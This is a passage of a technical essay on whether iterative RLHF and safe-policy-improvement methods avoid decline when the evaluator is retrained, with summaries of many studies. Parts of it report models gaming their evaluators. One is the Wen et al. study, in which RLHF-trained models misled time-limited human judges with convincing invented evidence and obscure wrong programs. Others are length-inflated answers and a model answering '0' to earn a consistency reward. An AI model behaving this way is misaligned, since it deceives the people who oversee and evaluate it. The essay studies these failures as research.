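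This approach doesn't require a model of how the environment works, but it works poorly on long sequences because the weights for each step are multiplied together. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each recorded action, the weight is about 38 after 20 steps and 83 million after 100. A few records can then dominate the estimate. According to Laroche and colleagues, the amount of data these methods need grows exponentially with the length of the task. A language model's answer can easily run to hundreds of steps.

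Laroche and colleagues' method, *SPIBB*, first counts how often each action appears in the dataset in each state. If an action's count in a state is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action and can change only the other probabilities. Suppose the old policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second action's count is below N in that state. The new policy keeps the second action at 0.3 and gives the remaining 0.7 to whichever of the other two has the higher estimated value.

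With probability at least 1−δ, the true gain is at least the estimated gain minus

(4V_max/(1−γ)) · √((2/N) · log(2 · |X| · |A| · 2^|X| / δ)),

where V_max is the largest possible return, |X| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. If the deduction is larger than the estimated gain, the theorem allows a loss up to the difference. Because N appears under a square root, halving the deduction takes four times as many observations of each action that the policy is free to change.

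### Where the reward comes from

The methods differ in what they guarantee and how they learn about the environment, but all measure every policy by one reward.

| Method | Guarantee | Compared with | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy iteration | A gain of at least A²/(8R) in each step | The previous policy | The task's reward function, which the agent samples by acting |
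| Trust-region bound | No loss in any step, given exact advantages | The previous policy | The task's reward function, which the agent samples by acting |
| High-confidence policy improvement | A return above a calculated bound, with high probability | The old policy's known performance | Rewards in the dataset |
| SPIBB | A loss no larger than a stated tolerance, with high probability | The policy that produced the data | Rewards in the dataset |

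An algorithm may still have to estimate the reward. SPIBB, for example, averages the recorded rewards for each action, and its error bound accounts for the error that comes from small samples. But the recorded rewards measure the quantity the developer wants to maximise, so more data brings the estimate closer to the true reward.

Retraining a reward model each round need not change what counts as good. *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search* (Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna, 2024) describes industrial controllers that alternate between training and deployment. After each deployment, the algorithm adds the new recordings to the dataset and refits its models of both the system and the reward. The machine itself supplies the rewards, so each refitted model estimates the same quantity as the last. The paper does not prove a guarantee for the whole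 sequence, but one could be stated in terms of that fixed quantity.

In RLHF, the evaluator's score replaces the measured reward. A developer could apply any of these methods within one round, while the reward model stays fixed, and the method's theorem would limit how far that model's score could fall. But the policy could still get worse by people's standards, and the next round would start with a different score. The theory behind Nie and colleagues' merging system has the same restriction, since it defines every gain under one evaluation distribution.

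### Tolerances add up even with a fixed reward

A guarantee for each step limits the loss over a run only to the extent that the steps add up. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Policy Improvement Operators*, write out this sum. Their method learns from recorded data and uses a formula to move each action a short way in the direction in which its estimated value rises. They prove a lower bound ζ_t on the change in return at step t, and over T steps these bounds add up:

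J(π_T) − J(π_0) ≥ ζ_1 + ζ_2 + … + ζ_T.

Each ζ_t is an estimated gain minus two deductions, one for limited data and one for treating the value function as a straight line near the current action. If the estimated gain exceeds the deductions, ζ_t is positive and guaranteed improvement accumulates over the run. If the deductions are larger, ζ_t is negative and possible losses accumulate, much as in the 2Kε bound for changing evaluators, even though the reward here never changes.

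The same happens if a developer applies SPIBB repeatedly and treats each new policy as the next baseline. If each round allows a loss of up to 0.02, ten rounds can lose 0.20 in total. And if each round's guarantee has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of the ten fails could be as high as 50%.

The sum is meaningful only because J is the same function in every term. If each round guaranteed a gain in a different reward, we could not use the total to compare the last policy with the first on any single measure.

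### Proofs that failed, and bounds that need millions of observations

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the proofs and tested how useful the guarantees were. One of the methods it covered was Soft-SPIBB, a successor to SPIBB that lets the policy change a little even where data are scarce. Its developers had called it provably safe, and two later publications had repeated the claim.

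The proof assumed that uncertainty does not grow too quickly from one step to the next. On average, the uncertainty about the next action had to be less than 1/γ times the uncertainty about the current one. Scholl and colleagues give a counterexample in which one state leads at random to n others. Each of those states has about 1/n as many observations as the first. Uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of observations, so it is about √n times higher at the next step. When γ is above roughly 0.71, two successor states are enough to violate the assumption.

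Scholl and colleagues also tested the assumption on the randomly generated problems that the method's developers had used as a benchmark. They found no policy and dataset that satisfied it for any discount factor above 0.6. They repaired the proof by also requiring that the new policy's actions look at least as good as the old policy's in every state.

Scholl and colleagues then checked how much data a useful guarantee would take on a small problem with 25 positions and five actions, in which a boat tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over. The old policy scored 29.5, random actions 20.7 and the best possible policy 43.1. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the score would fall by no more than 8, SPIBB would need about two million observations of an action in a given position before it could change that action's probability. With any realistic dataset, SPIBB would have copied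 the old policy, so they left it out of the experiment.

A tolerance of 8 is also very loose. It allows the score to fall from 29.5 to 21.5, barely above the score for acting at random. A second round with the same tolerance would allow a fall to 13.5, well below random.

The results were much better than the guarantees. The repaired version of Soft-SPIBB also had a guaranteed minimum of 21.5, but with a million recorded steps, its worst 1% of runs averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with a sharper estimate of the error. The bounds held in every run, although the test required them to hold in only 99%. In separate experiments with settings chosen for performance, the best of the SPIBB family was a variant with no safety proof. Restricting changes to well-observed actions therefore seems useful in practice, even when the formal guarantee is too weak to rely on.

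### Why approximate policy iteration doesn't keep getting worse

Approximate policy iteration looks like a counterexample to the idea that errors build up when a loop refits its evaluator. In each round, it fits a new estimate of the current policy's values and then takes a greedy step. As *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) points out, any single step can make the policy worse because of errors in the estimate. Yet if every estimate is within ε of the true values, the eventual shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

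2γε/(1−γ)²,

however many rounds the algorithm runs. This is a standard result, usually credited to Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis.

Call the shortfall after round k the gap, g_k. It is the largest amount, over all states, by which the best policy's value exceeds the current policy's. With exact values, a greedy step would shrink the gap to at most γ times its previous size. An error of up to ε in the estimates can add back at most 2γε/(1−γ), the possible loss from a greedy step that Kakade and Langford describe. So

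g_{k+1} ≤ γ · g_k + 2γε/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, each round removes at least a tenth of the gap and adds at most 0.018. At a gap of 0.18, the tenth removed is at least as large as the amount added, so the gap can grow no further. Adding up the worst-case loss from each round would allow a total loss of 1.8 over 100 rounds.

The refitted estimates do no lasting damage because the true values they approximate all come from the same fixed reward. Those values change as the policy changes, but the best possible policy stays the same. Each round's error is the distance between the estimates and the true values, and the next round estimates the true values again.

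The greedy step also helps the algorithm recover part of any earlier loss in performance, because it chooses the action with the highest estimated value in every state. If each new policy only had to be no worse than the last according to the estimate, actual performance could fall a little every round without recovering.

In the accumulated-error example, a loop that chose the highest-scoring of all possible policies would never have chosen one with a true quality of 0.50, because every evaluator would have scored the original policy far higher. In general, if an evaluator's error is at most ε on every policy, the policy with the highest score has a true quality within 2ε of the best possible, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

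RLHF also pushes policies towards high scores. However, overoptimisation shows that the evaluator's error is not small on some policies, and the divergence penalty keeps training from reaching the highest score.

Even with a fixed reward, the limit applies only to a policy's distance from the best one, so a policy that starts close to the best can still get worse until it reaches the limit. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), errors can make the policies oscillate or diverge when a neural network or similar model estimates the values, and conservative policy iteration still has no version for such models that keeps its guarantee for every step. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares the bounds for the ordinary and conservative algorithms and two related ones.

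### A gate that limits the share of mistakes

Gao and colleagues take a statistical approach to many rounds of updates. Their more careful gate, TRUST, limits the *false evolution rate*, which is the expected share of accepted updates that make the agent worse than the previous version by at least a chosen tolerance. If the gate accepts ten updates and two of them make the agent that much worse, the share in that run is 20%.

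In each round, TRUST tests the assumption that the new version is worse than the old one by at least the tolerance. The test works like a series of bets against this assumption, with a starting capital of 1. Both versions attempt the same validation tasks, and the capital grows when the new version does better and shrinks when it does worse. TRUST sets the odds so that the capital can't grow on average if the assumption is true. In that case, the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100.

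The capital that TRUST requires depends on an error budget for the whole run. If a budget of 30% is spread evenly over 30 rounds, the capital must reach 100 in the first round before TRUST accepts the update. TRUST requires less capital as it accepts more updates, because one mistake is then a smaller share of the total.

With this budget and a tolerance of 10 points, an average of 2.78% of the updates TRUST accepted were not improvements, compared with 45.59% for the greedy gate. This measure is stricter than the theorem because it counts any failure to improve, while the theorem covers only losses of 10 points or more. TRUST accepted only 11% to 21% of the real improvements, depending on the setting, while the greedy gate accepted 38% to 60%. Even so, TRUST's final agents gained slightly more on average, 24.8 points compared with 23.6.

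Gates designed to avoid even a single mistake in a whole run can stop progress altogether. Gao and colleagues tested two such gates. One never accepted an update, and the other accepted three across all its runs.

The validation tasks also become less useful when an agent meets them repeatedly, because later updates may suit those particular tasks. TRUST corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence from reused tasks. In one setting, 23% of accepted updates were not improvements when no correction was used, and a strong correction reduced that share to zero. The theorem holds only if the correction is large enough, and Gao and colleagues give no way to work out the right size from the data.

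All of this deals with sampling error. TRUST assumes one scoring function and one distribution of tasks for the whole run. It defines true quality as the average score over that distribution, so the scoring function is correct by definition. If a developer retrained that function every round, TRUST would limit how often an update scored worse under that round's function.

In the agreeableness example, TRUST would accept all ten updates if it had unlimited validation tasks, and accuracy would still fall by 0.55.

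## Does retraining on fresh outside labels prevent the decline?

The main argument for retraining is that it replaces an evaluator whose faults the policy has begun to exploit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, estimated how much this should help. They first trained policies against a single reward model and found that the gold score followed the formula

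R(d) = d · (α − β log d).

Here R is the gain in gold score since the start of training, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The coefficient α sets the rate of the early gains, and β sets how quickly the reward model's faults overtake them. (This β has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty.)

Suppose a developer covers the same distance in k rounds, collecting fresh labels and training a new reward model before each one. Every round covers a distance of d/k and begins on the steep early part of the curve, so the total gain is

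k · R(d/k) = d · (α − β log d) + β · d · log k.

Splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds, and retraining the evaluator between them, therefore adds β·d·log(k) to the gold score. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single round of distance 9 (a KL divergence of 81 nats) gains 1.09, down from a peak of 1.79 at a distance of about 4.5. Three rounds of distance 3, with retraining between them, gain 5.05.

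The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so each new reward model is as good as the first, and that distances add up across rounds. It can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, because the predicted extra gain would grow without limit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton expect it to fail once rounds become very short. They also found that β falls as reward models get larger, so for a given distance the formula predicts that retraining helps most when the reward model is small.

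Retraining doesn't remove the errors that affect α. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus random noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Only half of any gain in the score is then a gain in quality, because training selects for noise as much as for quality. If a new reward model has the same amount of noise, that share stays the same. This kind of error slows progress, but it can't make the gold score fall while the learned score rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mainly to errors on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, which fresh labels should correct.

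The benefit also depends on keeping each round short. With the same values of α and β, any round longer than a distance of about 12 (148 nats) ends with a lower gold score than it began with. Three rounds of distance 15 would each reduce the gold score by about 1.25, even with a new reward model every time.

### Four rounds with a fixed gold model

Wolf and colleagues ran the experiment with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. In each of four rounds, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. They tracked each policy's gold score on 2,000 held-out instructions and used eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four.

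They varied what the loop carries over from one round to the next:

| Carried over | Option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | All rounds pooled | Best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Labels | Equal samples from each round, total held constant | Slightly better than the newest labels alone |
| Labels | Newest round only | Much better than a single round |
| Reward models | Average or minimum of all scores so far | Little gain at 70 million parameters; close to pooled labels at 160 million |
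| Policy | Restart from the original | Most reliable |
| Policy | Start partway between the last starting point and the last policy | Steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover |
| Policy | Continue from the last policy | No recovery after round 2 |

With pooled labels and restarts, the reward model's scores moved closer to the gold scores in each round, and policies earned more gold reward for the same divergence. The improvements shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every configuration. But policies that restarted from the original kept positive gold scores at divergences where the first round's policies had collapsed.

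Pooling gives the fourth reward model four times as many labels as the first, so pooling's advantage could come from the number of labels or from the wider variety of answers they cover. The equal-sample option separates these explanations because it draws on every round but keeps the total constant. It did only slightly better than using the newest labels alone, which suggests that quantity mattered more. This fits an earlier result from Gao, Schulman and Hilton, whose reward models barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

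The newest-only option is the best evidence that retraining itself helps. Each of its later reward models learned from the same number of labels as the first, but those labels covered answers from a more recent policy, and the later policies avoided the collapse. However, this result is based on the fewest runs, because the configuration run with four seeds combined newest-only labels with restarts.

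Continuing from the last policy did worst, although it is the option that most resembles the formula, in which distances add up only if each round starts where the previous one ended. In the runs that continued from the last policy and sampled labels from every round, the policy overoptimised again in round 2, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds 3 and 4. Runs with the same sampling that restarted from the original policy improved every round, so the labels were good enough to train a better policy and the starting point made the difference. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety, because after long training the policy's answers had become so uniform that they gave further training little variation to learn from.

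This shows that a better evaluator can arrive too late to prevent the decline. It doesn't refute the formula, which assumes that a developer divides a given distance into short rounds. Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 training steps in every round with a very weak KL penalty, and their policies went well past the peak. A per-round test would probably have missed the problem too, because a policy that continues from the last one passes almost automatically.

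The paper also states that the final round consistently outperformed earlier ones for all methods. This seems to contradict its account of the method that continues from the last policy, in which performance declined further after round 2. That account is probably more reliable because it is more specific. The general statement is consistent with the paper's descriptions of the other methods.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of reward-model and gold scores and found some disagreement that the averages did not show. In every round, the distributions drew together early in training and then moved apart again at high divergence. A reward model can therefore have roughly the right average while misjudging the answers with the highest scores, which have the most influence on training.

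### How soon fresh labels help

Retraining helped most in the early rounds of Wolf and colleagues' simulation, but in an experiment in *Alignment Tampering* (2026), the benefit came late. The experiment began with preference data that favoured biased answers, and training made such answers much more common. In each further round, the researchers sampled four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts from the best policy so far and had GPT-4.1 rank them. They added these rankings to the existing data, trained a new reward model and restarted from the initial policy.

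In rounds 2 and 3, the share of biased answers rose during training much as it had in round 1, so a developer who stopped after round 3 would have concluded that retraining did nothing about the bias. The share rose more slowly in round 4, and retraining largely suppressed the bias only in round 5. By then the preference data had become less biased, because fewer pairs had the bias in the preferred answer alone. There was also a trade-off between removing the bias and maintaining answer quality.

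Further training the evaluator on old answers can also be counterproductive. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes an evaluator that reads several answers to a prompt and writes a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria for telling them apart. A second, fixed model checks each answer against the list. Researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent trained the evaluator on answers from the original policy, used it to train a new policy, and then compared two ways of continuing.

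Further training on the new policy's answers improved the evaluator, while further training on the original policy's answers helped less and in some cases made it worse. The updated evaluator then raised the new policy's results on all four writing and conversation benchmarks, while the older one produced smaller gains. As a policy improves, its answers all begin to meet the same broad criteria, and an evaluator that learned from weaker answers has trouble telling them apart. The comparison covers only one extra round with 8-billion-parameter models, so it provides little evidence about errors that build up over many rounds.

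The evaluator's training reward had two parts. One rewarded criteria that split the current policy's answers, so that some passed and others failed. The other rewarded criteria that put a set of already ranked answers in the right order. Splitting answers requires no outside labels, but it doesn't show which answers are better, because reversing every verdict would split them equally well. Only the ranked answers gave the evaluator an outside standard for that. On six benchmarks, the evaluator's average accuracy was 58.1% with both parts, 56.9% without the ranked answers and 52.7% without the reward for splitting. The reward for splitting therefore contributed more to accuracy in this test than the ranked answers did.

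### When the labels reward the wrong thing

In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, the gold model supplied the labels and also defined what counted as good. A real developer gets labels from people, who may approve of a bad answer. Write H(π) for the approval that a policy's answers would get from labellers under the conditions in which they actually work, measured on the same scale as J. The evaluator's error then has two parts:

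e_k(π) = [S_k(π) − H(π)] + [H(π) − J(π)].

Fresh labels reduce the reward model's error in predicting approval, but they can't reduce the gap between approval and the true objective. Gao, Schulman and Hilton call this gap the main limitation of their set-up. They give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball.

If labellers apply the same standards throughout a run, the second part behaves like the error of a single fixed evaluator, so its changes between rounds cancel, leaving only the difference between the start and end of the run. That difference can still be large because training searches for answers that people approve of, including some that they overrate, and an accurate reward model makes this search more effective.

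*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap with real people. Language models answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and argued for their answers. They also wrote programs. Readers without a time limit had already provided trusted answers to the questions, and an average of 34 automated tests checked whether each program was correct. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each argument, and 10 computing students had ten minutes to judge each program.

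After RLHF, the evaluators approved the model's output more often, by 6 to 9 percentage points on the questions and 14 on the programs, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators also became worse at spotting mistakes. On tasks the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. For wrong answers to the questions, it rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more varied tests for them, so they weren't being careless.

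The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. Its wrong arguments were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often. They trained each policy once and did not retrain the reward model. But if these evaluators had labeled the next round's data, they would have marked more of the wrong answers as good.

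The size of these effects is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the evidence may come from serious bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. In the question-answering task, the code cut each passage so short that the policy usually couldn't have worked out the answer, and the reward model received none of the passage. In those cases, the policy could raise its score only by sounding convincing.

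Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, used a newer model, and made some other changes. The share of correct answers then rose to about 70% during training, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. They corrected only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human study. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and question only how much ordinary training causes models to do so.

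The criticism makes the original percentages a poor guide to how a well-built system would behave. But people with a few minutes per answer still accepted more wrong answers from one model than from another. Policies probably exploit such mistakes more when it is harder to earn approval with correct answers. If the model can find the right answer and the labeller can check it, being correct is the easier way to score well. As tasks become too long or difficult for labellers to check, the original set-up becomes more realistic, because a labeller who can't read the whole source is in much the same position as a reward model that never saw it.

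### When people's standards change

The analysis so far assumes that the policy changes which answers people see, but not how they judge them. If their standards also change, H becomes H_k, a different function in each round, and the second part of the error no longer cancels. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes how this could happen. Users may favour traits such as flattery, optimism or warmth, and their preferences may move towards whatever their current model does. If the developer then updates the model on fresh preference data, the next model shows more of the trait. This would be a shared shift, with each new reward model accurately reflecting what users currently like.

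The paper presents this as a plausible mechanism and notes that users may stop preferring a trait once it becomes extreme. Its experiments with a different kind of repeated fine-tuning rarely made traits stronger.

One production system gives some evidence that labels can stay consistent over time. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat model that its developers improve in repeated rounds, retraining the reward models as each batch of preference data arrives. Between the September and December 2024 versions, the reward model's score on a test set covering all batches rose from 0.652 to 0.746 for one type of conversation data and from 0.573 to 0.650 for another. *CharacterFlywheel* concludes that labels from different periods agreed well enough for the developers to pool them.

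If preferences had reversed between batches, pooling the batches would have forced the reward model to fit contradictory labels, and this steady rise would have been unlikely. But the data cover only a few months, so a slow drift could have gone unnoticed. Labels can also agree from one batch to the next and still be wrong, if labellers always accept convincing mistakes.

### Where repeated retraining settles

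*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of models that change the data they later learn from. Its example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper's terms, a *performatively stable* model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data it produces itself.

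Their example of a biased coin shows how the two can differ. Suppose a forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.5 + θ, and the forecast influences the coin so that the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. If the forecast is 50%, the coin lands heads 70% of the time. Retraining changes the forecast to 70%, which raises the true probability to 74%. The next forecast is 74%, and the forecasts converge to 75%, where the forecast equals the true probability.

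But a forecast of 83% would do better, with an average squared error of 0.183 instead of 0.188. The coin would land heads about 77% of the time, so the forecast would be too high, but the coin would also be more predictable. The data from the 75% forecast don't show this, because 75% is the best possible forecast on those data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes stability in these terms: the data that a stable model produces cannot refute the claim that the model is optimal.

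The difference is small for the coin, but it can be as large as possible. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that retraining can settle on the worst model available. In a simple version of their construction, a model is a number θ between −1 and 1, deploying it produces the data point z = 0.75θ, and its loss is θ²/2 − θz. Retraining picks the θ with the lowest loss on the latest data, which turns out to be 0.75 times the previous θ. Starting from θ = 1, the first three rounds go as follows (lower losses are better):

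| Round | Old θ | New θ | Old model's loss on current data | New model's loss on current data | New model's loss on the data it then produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | −0.250 | −0.281 | −0.141 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | −0.141 | −0.158 | −0.079 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.42 | −0.079 | −0.089 | −0.044 |

In every round, the new model beats the old one on the current data, so it would pass a per-round test. Once in use, however, each model has a higher loss than its predecessor had. The loss rises from −0.250 towards 0, the highest loss possible in the example. The data are fresh every time and contain no errors. The loss still rises because each comparison uses data that the old model produced, and using the new model changes those data. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, in which people hear their own ideas confirmed without learning whether those ideas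 hold up elsewhere.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove conditions under which retraining works well. Let s measure how much the data change when the model changes, c the minimum curvature of the loss, and b how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. If s is less than c/b, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most sb/c. Every stable model also lies within 2Ls/c of every optimal one, where L measures how sensitive the loss is to the data. Retraining therefore ends close to the best model when the data change only slightly with the model.

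When they respond strongly, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever.

Wolf and colleagues apply this theory to RLHF by treating the reward model as the predictor. A reward model is stable if it stays the same after the developer trains a policy against it, labels that policy's answers and retrains the reward model on those labels. Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in a reward model can greatly change which policy scores best, so the condition that guarantees convergence generally does not hold.

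Even if retraining converged, the policy could still be worse than π_0 by the true objective, because the loss in this theory measures how well the reward model predicts labels, not how good the policy is. If a policy's answers all persuade labellers in the same predictable way, a reward model can predict the labels on them very well, and further rounds of labelling might then change nothing. A developer who sees successive reward models stop changing therefore knows that they already predict the new labels, but not whether the policy is good.

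### When a changed evaluator is a correction

Even when the policy influences the labels, a change in the evaluator may be a correction rather than an error. To tell which it is, a developer needs to know why the labels changed.

Sometimes the policy's answers have changed but the standard for judging them has not. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, later reward models gave lower scores to answers that the first one had overrated. The gold model would also have scored those answers lower in round 1 if the policy had produced them then. In such cases the new evaluator corrects the old one, and a fall in an old policy's score means the earlier score was inflated.

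In other cases the objective itself has changed. If a tax rule changes, the evaluator should mark down an answer that was correct last year. The developer should then judge both π_0 and π_K by the new rule, because under the old one a policy that has kept up with the law would seem to have declined. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* describes a production system that answers questions in WeChat's search service. Its developers replace the set of ranked answers with newer ones so that the evaluator follows changing objectives. In a test on live traffic, the resulting model increased searches, time spent and positive user behaviour compared with the previous production model. These are reasonable signs of usefulness, though people may also spend longer on a service because its answers are agreeable.

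Labels can also change because the policy has become better at persuading people. Giving labellers more time and information should help to tell these errors from corrections. If labellers reverse their verdict after reading the whole source or running the full set of tests, the quick verdict was a mistake, and an evaluator trained on it has moved away from J. In a comparison of this kind, Wen and colleagues set three-minute judgements against the verdicts of readers who had no time limit. This method works only while careful people can still find the mistakes.

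A developer could also ask whether the labels would have changed if people had continued to see only π_0's answers. If so, the cause lies outside the loop. If not, the policy changed the labels, possibly for the better. For example, a programmer who reads many clear programs may get better at noticing confusing ones, and so give better labels.

The hardest cases are those where using the model changes people's preferences and they still endorse the new ones on reflection. Someone who has grown used to warm, encouraging replies may sincerely prefer them, even with unlimited time to think. More labels would not show whether the first evaluator or the last is right. The developer has to decide whether J represents what users wanted before they used the model or what they want now.

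## What happens when the evaluator learns from the policy's own judgements?

Collecting labels from people in every round is slow and expensive, so some training loops take them from the policy itself. A mistake by the policy can then become part of the standard for judging its successor. The shared shift in the agreeableness example could arise this way in practice, because the same model produces both the answers and the judgements of them.

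### A policy that grades its own answers

A *self-rewarding language model*, a design that Weizhe Yuan and colleagues published in 2024, is both the policy and the evaluator. In each round, the model writes several answers to each prompt and scores them according to written instructions, for example with up to five points for relevance and completeness. Developers then train it on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, usually with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which raises the probability of the higher-scoring answer relative to the lower-scoring one without a separate reward model. The updated model writes and scores the answers in the next round, so the evaluator S_k is π_{k−1} with a different prompt.

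Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran three rounds of self-rewarding training with Mistral-7B-Instruct. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran four with Llama-3.1-8B. Both measured progress on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model judges the policy's answers to 805 instructions against those of another GPT-4 model. The benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

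| Round | Mistral: win rate | Mistral: length-controlled | Mistral: length (characters) | Llama: win rate | Llama: length-controlled | Llama: length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1,549 | 6.0% | 8.7% | 1,324 |
| 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1,916 | 11.0% | 13.3% | 1,567 |
| 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 2,446 | 15.7% | 17.0% | 1,789 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 2,871 | 17.1% | 17.5% | 1,865 |
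| 4 | – | – | – | 19.7% | 19.9% | 1,882 |

Mistral's raw win rate rose in every round, but its length-controlled rate peaked after the first round and then fell by 2.7 points as its answers grew 50% longer. The last policy was still half a point ahead of the starting model, so the run ended with a small gain, not an overall decline. The GPT-4 judge had no connection to the loop but also tends to favour long answers, so an outside judge can share the loop's error.

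The Llama run went better. Its length-controlled win rate more than doubled, and its scores on tests with checkable answers rose slightly, for example from 53.0% to 55.0% on school maths problems and from 50.5% to 51.8% on factual questions. These gains are much smaller than the gain in win rate, but the training prompts were general instructions, and the results show no sign of a hidden decline.

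Zhou and colleagues also compared the model's written judgements with its implicit reward. A model trained with DPO has an implicit reward, which measures how much more probable an answer has become compared with a reference model. If self-rewarding works as intended, the two should agree. On Mistral-7B they disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round, about the rate expected by chance. For pairs from the previous round, the implicit reward mostly reproduces the labels that the model trained on, so this disagreement is largely between the current judge and the previous one.

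A much better judge would also disagree with its predecessor. But on a benchmark of answer pairs with known labels, the judge was right only about 50% of the time with Mistral-7B and 60% with Mistral-7B-Instruct. Mistral-7B gained almost nothing over three rounds, starting and ending with a length-controlled rate of 10.7%.

The same loop did much better when Zhou and colleagues trained the two internal rewards to agree and used only the pairs on which they did. Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-controlled rate rose from 22.1% to 35.0%. On pairs where the two rewards agreed, their accuracy improved from round to round, whereas in the ordinary loop it gradually fell. Zhou and colleagues also penalised long answers in the judge's scores, but removing this penalty in a separate test on Mistral-7B lowered the result by only about 1.5 points.

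Wang and colleagues identify a different reason for stalling. As the policy improves, its worst answers become nearly as good as its best. The gap between the chosen and rejected answers, as scored by a separate model, shrank ninefold over the Llama run, and two similar answers provide little training signal for DPO. When they took the rejected answer from the starting model whenever that model's worst answer scored lower than the current policy's, the length-controlled rate after four rounds was 25.7% instead of 19.9%. A separate 13-billion-parameter judge also gave better results than self-judging, while a 6-billion-parameter one made little difference.

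### The majority answer as the label

When each question has a single final answer, a developer can have the model answer it several times, use the most common answer as the label, and train the model by rewarding every attempt that matches. The evaluator's average score is then the share of attempts that agree with the majority, so it measures consistency directly and correctness only if the majority is right.

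*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proposition that this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not the answer is correct. The result can still be a large improvement. Suppose the model's most common answer is correct on 70 of 100 questions, and the model gives it 60% of the time. On the other 30, the most common answer is wrong, and the model is right 20% of the time. Average accuracy starts at 48%. If the probability of the most common answer reaches 1 on every question, average accuracy rises to 70%, although accuracy on those 30 questions falls to zero.

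Real training is less predictable than this. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes training on majority votes as a race between the leading answers. In this account, the outcome is random even when each training step is small, because the reward comes from the model's own random samples, so a correct answer with a narrow lead can lose.

Wrong labels also do less damage if they push the model in unrelated directions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether errors in the majority-vote reward have a shared component across a batch of questions. If they don't, the errors should largely average out, and training can resemble training on true labels.

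In several experiments, the errors did not cancel. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), accuracy on separate test questions improved at first, then collapsed just as the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence from the original model suddenly jumped. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compared majority votes with true labels for training a 7-billion-parameter model on problems from a 2024 maths competition. With majority votes, agreement rose much faster and soon reached its ceiling, after which accuracy levelled off at around step 125.

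*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) applied the method to a chart-reading model, training it on its own majority answers for five kinds of chart and testing it on two others. With one rendering of each chart, accuracy on the two new kinds fell in all five runs, by 8.4 to 18.8 points. On the kinds used in training, it fell in three runs and rose by a point or less in two. Where the majority had been wrong from the start, notably on scatter plots, training made the model more likely to give the wrong answer, though the size of this effect varied.

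A policy can also learn to repeat the same answer regardless of the question. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Every attempt gave the same answer, so each received the full reward.

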